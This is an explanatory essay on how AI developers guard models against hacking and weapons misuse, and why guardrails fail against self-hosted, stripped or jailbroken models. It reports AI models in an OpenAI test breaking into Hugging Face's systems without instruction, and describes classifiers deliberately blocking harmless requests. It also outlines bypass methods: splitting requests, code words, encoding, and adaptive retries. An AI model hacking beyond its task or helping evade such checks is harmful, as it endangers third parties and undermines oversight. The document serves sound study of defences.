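# Guardrails in deployed AI models, and why they do not bind people who have unprotected versions

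## What are guardrails, and what is an unprotected model?

Guardrails, or safeguards, are measures an AI developer uses to try to stop people from using its model for harm. The most familiar is a chatbot's refusal to help with harmful tasks, such as writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Others include programs that scan each request, staff who close suspicious accounts, and identity checks on customers who want the more dangerous functions. An unprotected version of a model is a copy that runs without working guardrails, either because someone removed them or switched them off, or because the developer never added any.

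### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is for practical purposes a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. Afterwards, the weights determine what the model does with any input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it can run, study and change the model.

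With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the file. The user types into an app, or has a program send requests, and each request goes to computers run by the developer or a partner company. The model works out its answer there, and only the answer comes back. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developer publishes the file and anyone can download it. People often call these models "open source", though strictly that term also requires the training code and data, under a permissive licence. Access to the weights is what matters for misuse, whether or not a model meets that definition.

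*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the difference. CAISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by sending questions to cloud services. To test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. Z.ai never received the questions and could not block them. CAISI's servers used data-centre chips. Small models fit on a laptop, but running a model of this size yourself may well mean renting the hardware.

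A developer can also correct a closed model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI could withdraw its download link, but the copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

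### In the model, around it and at the door

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the many guardrails that the forum's members, who are AI developers, use or are researching. Developers usually use several at once. A guardrail's place in the system mostly determines what happens to it when someone else gets the model's weights.

After the first phase of training, a model has broad abilities and will try to answer almost anything. Developers then train it to refuse some requests, either by showing it examples of declined requests or by rewarding answers that human or AI graders prefer. This training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too. CAISI's self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2, for example, still refused most hacking requests that were plainly malicious. But the person holding the weights can train the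 model again. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that refusal training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place, and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Some developers have tried to make refusal training harder to reverse, but *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that dozens of examples and a matter of minutes were enough to defeat the methods it reviewed.

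Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This protection is more durable because a later user has no hidden ability to unlock. In a joint study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found such filtering more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. However, filtering is hard to apply to hacking, because the knowledge that lets a model attack a system is largely the same knowledge that lets it defend one. Casper and colleagues list separating the two as an unsolved problem.

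Some guardrails are extra programs that run alongside the model. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Probes are simple detectors that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. Monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns in how a customer uses the service. A developer can publish a classifier together with the weights, but the person who runs the model decides whether to switch it on, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. UK AISI agrees but still recommends shipping them because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give honest companies something to build into their products.

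Developers restrict who can use a model through accounts, identity checks, bans and tiers of access that reserve some functions for approved customers. These restrictions depend on the developer controlling every way to access the model. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without an account, so the developer can't ban them. A website such as Hugging Face can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

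*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, puts monitoring and access control into a single "deployment-level" group. That grouping makes sense when asking who can escape them, because both run on machines the developer controls and stop working as soon as the model runs somewhere else.

### Kinds of unprotected version

An open-weight model is not automatically an unprotected one. A person who uses GLM-5.2 through a hosting company is subject to whatever filters that company runs, and an untouched download still has its refusal training. The copies without working guardrails come from four places:

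- People remove the refusals from open-weight models and share the result. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, reported more than 6,500 models on that site in July 2026 with tags indicating such removal.
- Some developers release open weights with few refusals in the first place, at least for certain tasks.
- Developers and outside testers run versions of closed models with safeguards turned off, to measure what the model can do when nothing holds it back.
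- A thief could copy the weights of a closed model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Very different people have access to these copies. The public cannot get test versions, so they matter more as a source of accidents than as a tool for criminals. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced refusals for hacking requests, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Nobody had told the models to do this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion to their attempts to solve the test problems.

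Test versions also complicate comparisons between open and closed models. When CAISI measured the hacking skill of three leading closed models, it used copies with the surrounding safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot obtain. An attacker who signs up for the public service gets the same model with its classifiers on, so its advantage over a downloaded model is probably smaller for that attacker than the scores suggest.

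### The central argument

The case that guardrails have a built-in limit is short:

1. A guardrail acts only on use that passes through it.
2. People can use some capable models without passing through any working guardrail.
3. Guardrails therefore do not bind the people who have such models.

The first premise is true almost by definition for classifiers and bans. Refusal training is a harder case because it sits in the weights and acts wherever the model runs. It fits the premise only if we add that whoever holds the weights can remove it. Data filtering is the exception. If a developer could keep a dangerous skill out of a model altogether, and nobody could easily teach it back, the argument would fail for that skill. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for hacking.

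The second premise is a factual claim, and most of the dispute is over the word "capable". There is no serious doubt that people can escape the guardrails of a model they host themselves; CAISI states this flatly in its summary. On capability, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

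This conclusion applies to people who have unprotected models, but does not establish how many such people there are. Download counts do not show this either, since most people who download a model have no criminal purpose and many never alter its refusals. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and worry chiefly about highly motivated users. Ready-made copies, however, make lack of skill less of a barrier. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a related point to Stokel-Walker, saying that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone goes further.

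How capable the models are is also uncertain, and published descriptions of the same model can differ. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as clearly worse than both at hacking.

Guardrails still prevent some harm, even though they do not bind people who have unprotected models. A criminal group with its own copy of a weaker model may want help from a stronger one, and guardrails on the best closed models can block that help. Guardrails can also stop people who would never set up a server to run a model themselves.

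Some commentators draw a much stronger conclusion. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argued in July 2026 that governments will need to put less effort into mandating guardrails and more into tightening the security of their own and private systems. It called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The three steps above are not enough to support that recommendation, which also requires unprotected models to be widespread and so close in capability to the best closed models that guarding the closed ones achieves little. The article assumes both, describing a future in which everyone runs a top model on a desktop computer. The advice is reasonable for that future, but judging how near it is requires evidence.

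### Why hacking is the main example

Developers also build guardrails against other dangers, above all help with biological and chemical weapons. Hacking shows the difficulties more clearly, partly because many of the requests are dual-use, meaning that an attacker and a defender could make them in the same words. For example, a company that wants to know whether a flaw in its own product is serious will ask a model to demonstrate an attack on it, and an attacker would ask for the same demonstration. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) describes models with hacking skills as a gain for both attackers and defenders.

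CAISI ran into the problem when it designed a set of 30 hacking requests that any guarded model ought to refuse. It had to give each request an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in exploit development, the work of turning a software flaw into a usable attack, without stating any such purpose, and the model refused none. A developer cannot simply train the model to refuse these tasks too, because security researchers do the same work for a living.

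The other reason is that a computer can check whether a hacking attempt worked. ExploitBench, the public test from which CAISI took those ten tasks, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test then checks for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. CAISI's biology questions allow no similar check, and measure whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was right.

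Automatic checking has a drawback, because a developer can use the same kind of test to train a model. Z.ai had the successor model, GLM-5.3, practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. According to Axios, the company judged the result so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. A high score on ExploitBench also does not mean that a model can carry out a successful crime. The test gives the model a known flaw and its fix, whereas an intruder has to find a way into a particular organisation's network and may have to get past people who are watching for intrusions.

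## How do guardrails detect and block hacking?

A customer of a hosted AI service might paste in a description of a flaw in web-server software and ask for a program that exploits it. The customer may be a tester the server's owner hired to attack it, or a criminal who wants to break in. Some guardrails act on the request before the customer sees an answer, while others act much later on the account that sent it.

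GovAI's survey, published in August 2026, sorts safeguards against extreme misuse into five practices: filtering the training data, training the model further so that it behaves well, testing it before release, monitoring its use, and controlling access to it. Developers do the first three before release, and the test results help them decide how strict the monitoring and access controls should be. They combine these practices because each has gaps, and if one fails, another may still stop the harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this approach "defence-in-depth" in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Much of the public detail about how these safeguards work comes from Anthropic.

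### Refusal training

The model itself may decline, if its refusal training covers requests like this one. It uses the whole conversation, including any files the customer has added, but it usually has no information about who the customer is or what they asked in earlier conversations. A refusal requires no extra computing, because the model would have written some answer anyway.

Refusal training works best when a request is openly malicious. The exploit request isn't, and neither were the exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 accepted in CAISI's test. Bengio and colleagues add that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across so many uses. The people who rate a model's answers during training also give inconsistent and sometimes mistaken feedback.

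Refusal training also does badly against people who disguise what they want. A jailbreak is an input that gets a guarded model to give help its guardrails should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a collection of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against a Claude model protected only by its training. The model refused 14% of them. These attempts were designed to get past refusals, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model treats an ordinary bad request, but it explains why Anthropic wanted a second system that did not depend on the model's judgement.

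### Classifiers on the request and the answer

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic ran two classifiers alongside the model. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it.

To train them, the team started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers for each category. The team translated and rephrased these, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and had a model invent further attacks. Finally, the team trained language models to label the examples, along with a large pool of harmless conversations.

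With this method, a developer can respond to a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real attackers to supply them. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one, because without it a classifier tends to flag everything on a subject.

Customers expect to see an answer appear word by word, so the system has to check it as it is being written. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. During training, each unfinished answer has the same label as the finished one, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. The system has to act quickly because it can't take back text that the customer has already read. In one trial, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more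 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

With the classifiers on, the guarded model refused more than 95% of the same kind of jailbreak attempts, but refusals on ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. These figures come from automated tests of an improved version. Human testers instead attacked an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a jailbreak that worked across most of the forbidden questions and found none.

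### Why most flagged requests are harmless

An extra 0.38 percentage points amounts to 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the million requests were malicious, and attacks are probably rare.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

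| | Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,095 | about 994,905 |

Of the 5,095 flagged requests, 95 are malicious, or 1.9%, so the service blocks more than 50 harmless requests for each malicious one it stops. This happens even though the detector classifies more than 99% of requests correctly, because only one in 10,000 requests is malicious.

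Catching more attacks would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would still be wrong in 98 of every 100 flags. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would help much more, because the service would flag about 595 requests and 16% of them would be malicious. But it is difficult to build a detector that is both that accurate and cheap enough to run on every request.

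Alternatively, a service can use the cheap detector to choose which requests to send to a better one. Say the better detector flags 95% of the malicious requests it receives and clears 98% of the harmless ones. It would receive 5,095 requests and block about 190, nearly half of them malicious. Even if it cost 100 times as much per request as the cheap detector, it would raise the total bill by only about half, because it would run on just 0.5% of the traffic. However, the service would miss about ten attacks, compared with five using the cheap detector alone. The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second check removes few of the false flags.

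### From two classifiers to a cheap probe

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins by describing two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces and have the model reassemble them, which got past the classifier that checked requests. They could also have the model answer in code words, which got past the classifier that checked answers because it couldn't see the request that explained the code.

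The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as it is being written, together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers. The team then had a smaller classifier screen everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which made the decision. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computing to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier had needed. The smaller classifier then accounted for about 77% of the remaining computing, so any large further saving had to come from there.

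The team replaced the small classifier with a probe. To produce each token, a language model computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe takes these numbers, which the model has to compute anyway, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, and adds up the results. The formula is:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

In this formula, *a* stands for the activations, *w* and *b* are values the probe learns in training, and σ turns any number into a probability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate model as a classifier needs about 8 billion.

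A probe this simple can react to a single odd word, so in training the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that only a sustained signal would count. They also adjusted the training for answers that begin innocently and become harmful later. A standard method would penalise the probe for scoring the innocent opening as harmless, so they gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm.

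On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier, but it wrongly flagged harmless scientific questions more often. It therefore works well as a first filter but poorly for making the final decision. The probe and the separate classifier also overlapped less in their mistakes than two separate classifiers did, which is the condition the invented example depended on. The finished system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the system also runs the separate classifier and bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier.

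For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", meaning a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic.

The paper compares four designs. A "serious bypass" in this table is a jailbreak that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

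| System | Computing, relative to the older pair | Serious bypasses found | Bypasses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

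The fall in computing is the clearest result. The 3.5% is a share of the computing the older classifiers used, not the amount the safeguard adds to running Claude. The ranking on bypasses is much less certain, because the three newer designs differ by only a few discovered bypasses. One more against the last design would have made it look worse than the other two. Together, the newer designs do have a lower rate than the older pair of classifiers.

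Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older pair refused 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its main achievement was to make strong filtering possible with little compute.

OpenAI also checks in two steps, according to Cunningham and colleagues. For biology, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one that uses more computation then examines the conversations that are. Anthropic's first step looks for signs of attempts to get around the safeguards. For hacking, a filter by topic would probably send a large share of programming work to the second step, since so much of it touches on security.

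### What the strongest models block

Anthropic tested classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in both of its papers. The classifiers' error rates don't carry over to hacking, where dual-use requests are much more common.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply for it.

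The first models in this series, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. Anthropic later published a list of the hacking activities that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, destroying data, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
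| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests, moving from one machine to another inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
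| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The exploit request belongs in the high-risk row, so Fable 5 should block it whether the customer is a tester or a criminal. The classifier doesn't have to distinguish between them because Anthropic has decided not to fulfil such requests for either one through this product. The prohibited row also includes some dual-use work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of networks, but it blocks both activities because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

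Anthropic would rather let Fable find a flaw that many widely available models can also find, so that someone can fix it. It wants the classifier to intervene if no other model could find the flaw. As other models improve, including the ones people can download, more flaw-finding should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Anthropic blocks attempts to turn a flaw into an exploit automatically, regardless of what other models can do.

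Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between categories, and a developer can choose which kind of mistake they make more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the harmless requests just inside it, such as routine security checks.

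When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the customer gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request. A programmer who sets off the filter with an ordinary debugging question still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. A request for an exploit should fail again, because the safeguards Anthropic described for its Opus and Sonnet models in July 2026 also covered exploitation and the building of attack tools. Customers could apply to have those blocks lifted, but not the blocks on ransomware or mass data theft.

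A block can also stop the work. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's blog post, reproduces the error message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The message cited Anthropic's usage policy, linked to an application for vetted access, and suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued. Anthropic approved the writer for dual-use work a few days after the application.

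Developers can change a classifier much faster than they can retrain the main model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

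### How often Fable's filters get in the way

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to the older model. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption rather than the false-flag rate. It is also a share of sessions, which may each contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in the weapons study. But if attackers are anywhere near as rare as in the invented example, most of the people blocked were not attackers.

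The filters also interfere with work unrelated to hacking. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming and computer tasks that involve no hacking. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to its hacking safeguards.

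Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that the September update, which brought Fable 5.1, could mean roughly 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session for some users. According to the system card, the technical report published with that model, the safety margin was still wide because the model had become better at hacking, and the filters still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5. In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer hacking-related blocks than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

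If both reductions applied to the same users, about a sixth of the original blocks would remain. This estimate is generous because the September figure covered only some users. Neither percentage shows how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.2 are as robust as the previous ones. If so, most of the blocks Anthropic removed had been stopping harmless requests, as the base rates would suggest.

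### Reviewing sessions and accounts

Some attackers will get an answer, perhaps by disguising the request or dividing the work into steps that look harmless one at a time. The developer can then examine what the account has done over a longer period.

A review done after the model has answered can use slower and more expensive tools because no customer is waiting. In 2025, Anthropic described running stronger classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones might have missed. The offline classifiers can examine a whole session and compare it with earlier ones, but they cannot prevent the first harmful answer, and they need stored conversations. For that reason, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the hacking filters for approved security workers, generally requires them to let the company retain their data.

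In the invented example of a million requests, 98% of the detector's flags were wrong, but the same detector becomes much more useful if the developer counts flags by account. Suppose the requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and that ten of the accounts are malicious, with ten malicious requests apiece. The detector will flag a typical malicious account nine or ten times, while a harmless account will get an average of half a flag. If the false flags fall at random, only one or two of the 9,990 harmless accounts will get five or more. A developer who examines every account with at least five flags will look at about a dozen, and ten of them will be malicious.

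In practice, false flags are concentrated in certain accounts. Someone who tests networks for a living will set off the detector repeatedly, so a real list of suspicious accounts will contain many more defenders than this calculation suggests. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts to keep each one below the threshold. Flag counts can help choose which accounts to examine, but they aren't enough to justify a ban.

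Anthropic's investigators also found that the number of techniques an account uses is a weak guide to how dangerous it is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse. The most dangerous account belonged to the group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. That account used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the group had connected Claude to hacking tools and let the model carry out one stage of the attack after another with little human direction. A classifier that judges each request separately could easily miss this. Anthropic says it is developing signals for such patterns, including long chains of steps that a model performs by itself and changes of direction that the model decides on during an attack.

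Guru and colleagues score each account from 0 to 100 to decide which ones matter most. The score adds together the threat the user appears to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Under those formulas, a user who clearly means harm and has built working malware with Claude's help could score zero because there is no known victim. Adding the factors keeps that account near the top of the list. The score ranks accounts for attention and does not estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

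### Investigation, bans and sharing

Human investigators take over when the evidence needs interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team gets leads from the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and how, and try to identify who is behind it where the evidence allows. They can consider information that an automatic filter lacks, such as a link between the account and a known criminal group. An investigation takes far longer than a classifier's decision, and a company can't investigate thousands of flags a day, which is another reason the automatic stages have to reduce the number of cases first.

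If the investigators conclude that an account is malicious, Anthropic bans it. A ban stops all use of the account, including harmless-looking steps that no classifier would have blocked. It doesn't undo the help the user has already received, and the user may try to return under another name. Anthropic also uses what the team learns to improve the classifiers. After the study of banned accounts, it extended its classifiers and probes to cover techniques common among the most dangerous users.

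Anthropic also shares findings with governments and other companies, including technical indicators (traces such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file) and descriptions of how a group operates. Another AI company can search its records for the same traces and may find that the group has an account there too. If the group has moved to a model on its own computers, no AI company has records of that use, although the owner of a network under attack may still recognise the address or the file.

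## Why can guardrails be bypassed even where they are in force?

A customer of a closed model cannot switch off its guardrails, but can sometimes get past them with the right wording. This is partly because developers are careless. But a guardrail also has to assess a request by its text, it was trained on a limited set of examples, and a customer who fails can usually try again.

### The text does not show the purpose

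Someone can bypass a guardrail by leaving out their harmful reason for asking a question. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a person who wants a gun in order to shoot into a crowd can ask only how to get a gun. The useful part of the answer stays the same.

Timm and colleagues, who work with the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran into this problem when they designed a test of closed models, for which they wanted technical requests that would be harmful whoever made them. Two outside experts rated each request, partly on whether someone could reword it innocently without changing its substance. The experts mostly agreed, but in chemistry and explosives they partly disagreed about how harmful the requests were and whether the requests made technical sense, probably because the same procedures are also used in industry and teaching. A classifier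 has to make the same judgement in a fraction of a second, on requests that nobody has selected for being clear-cut.

A developer can't reliably identify dishonest users by whether they give a reason for a request, because honest users rarely explain themselves and dishonest users can invent a reason. With only the text to go on, the developer has to answer everyone who sends a given request or refuse them all. Anthropic chose to refuse everyone when it blocked exploit development on Fable 5.

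### Harmful projects have harmless parts

Most of the work in a large project is ordinary. Someone planning to break into a company's network needs to know how the company's software works, how the network is arranged and how to write programs that move files around. System administrators ask about all of these every day. An attacker can ask about each part in a separate conversation, or ask different companies' models, and then combine the answers.

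Anthropic's exchange classifier was designed to catch harmful material split into pieces that the model reassembles, so it can't detect when attackers assemble the pieces on their own computers. Reviewing a whole account helps if the attacker uses only one account, but no company can see what a customer asks its competitors' models.

Dividing the work limits the help an attacker can get, though, because someone has to know which parts the project needs and how they fit together. Beginners often want help with exactly that. An expert who already has the plan and only wants to go faster loses much less.

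### Refusal is learned from examples

Developers teach models to refuse largely by example, so refusal becomes less reliable the further a request is from those examples. Some jailbreaks therefore change a request's form but keep its meaning, for example by translating or encoding it. According to Timm and colleagues, the model may have had less safety training on requests in the new form.

Making a model more capable does not stop people from bypassing its guardrails, and can make bypassing them easier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how an attacker and a strong model might converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. AISI also compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that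 robustness depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into defences.

That effort is uneven. AISI found safeguards against biological misuse much stronger than most others, partly because companies build some monitoring models for only one subject. Even within a subject, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

A model can also learn to resist the attacks its developer knows about but still fail against an attacker who adapts. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, includes one test with attacks fixed in advance and another, called PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request after each failure. A score of 100 means complete resistance.

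| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Attacks that adapt (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

Grok 4.1 looks about as safe as Claude 4.5 when tested on fixed jailbreaks, but their safety differs widely against an attacker who learns from refusals. A developer that tests only with a list of known attacks could easily miss this difference.

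### Trying again

Suppose a single attempt to get past a guardrail succeeds with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent, meaning that earlier failures don't change the chance. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the guardrail stops 98 of every 100 attempts on average, which sounds good. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts fails every time with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and so succeeds at least once with probability 87%. Improving the guardrail helps, but the attacker can compensate with more attempts:

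| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

If a guardrail fails a tenth as often, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts to get past it. Those extra attempts may take very little effort if a program makes them.

Real attempts are not independent, however. An average success rate of 2% may mean that a few wordings work nearly every time and the rest never do. In that case, repeating a wording that has failed is unlikely to help. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts.

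Account monitoring makes repeated attempts harder, because every failure leaves evidence. Suppose each failed attempt raises a flag and the company bans an account at the fifth. The attacker then has five attempts per account and a 9.6% chance of success with each account. Making 100 attempts takes 20 accounts. If opening an account requires only an email address, replacing banned accounts is a nuisance. If it requires a payment card or an identity check, and the company can tell that the accounts belong together, the attacker may run out of accounts long before the odds become favourable. Bans are also more effective on a service that notices failures quickly, since an attacker can send many requests before a slow review catches up.

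An attacker who wants a single dangerous answer has to get past the guardrails only once, while the defender has to stop every attempt. A long hacking operation is harder to hide, because the attacker needs help at many steps and a company can notice any of them. If each of 20 steps independently had a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the whole operation would go unnoticed only 36% of the time.

A universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, restores much of the attacker's advantage because the attacker has to find it only once and can then reuse it or share it. Professional testers therefore spend most of their effort looking for universal jailbreaks.

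### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and policy for the US Congress, tried to get attack plans out of the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

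The safeguards responded in all four cases by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but investigators used common techniques to get past them each time. Each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, and judged them viable.

The plans did contain mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports misplaced roads in one and an overlooked obstruction in another. It also describes the companies' replies. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked on safety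 with each release. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Google's objection is partly fair. Anthropic's Fable 5, which has a wider safety margin, did not come out until June. But GAO used well-known techniques on products the public was using at the time, so the result is good evidence that ordinary guardrails did not stop a persistent user in spring 2026.

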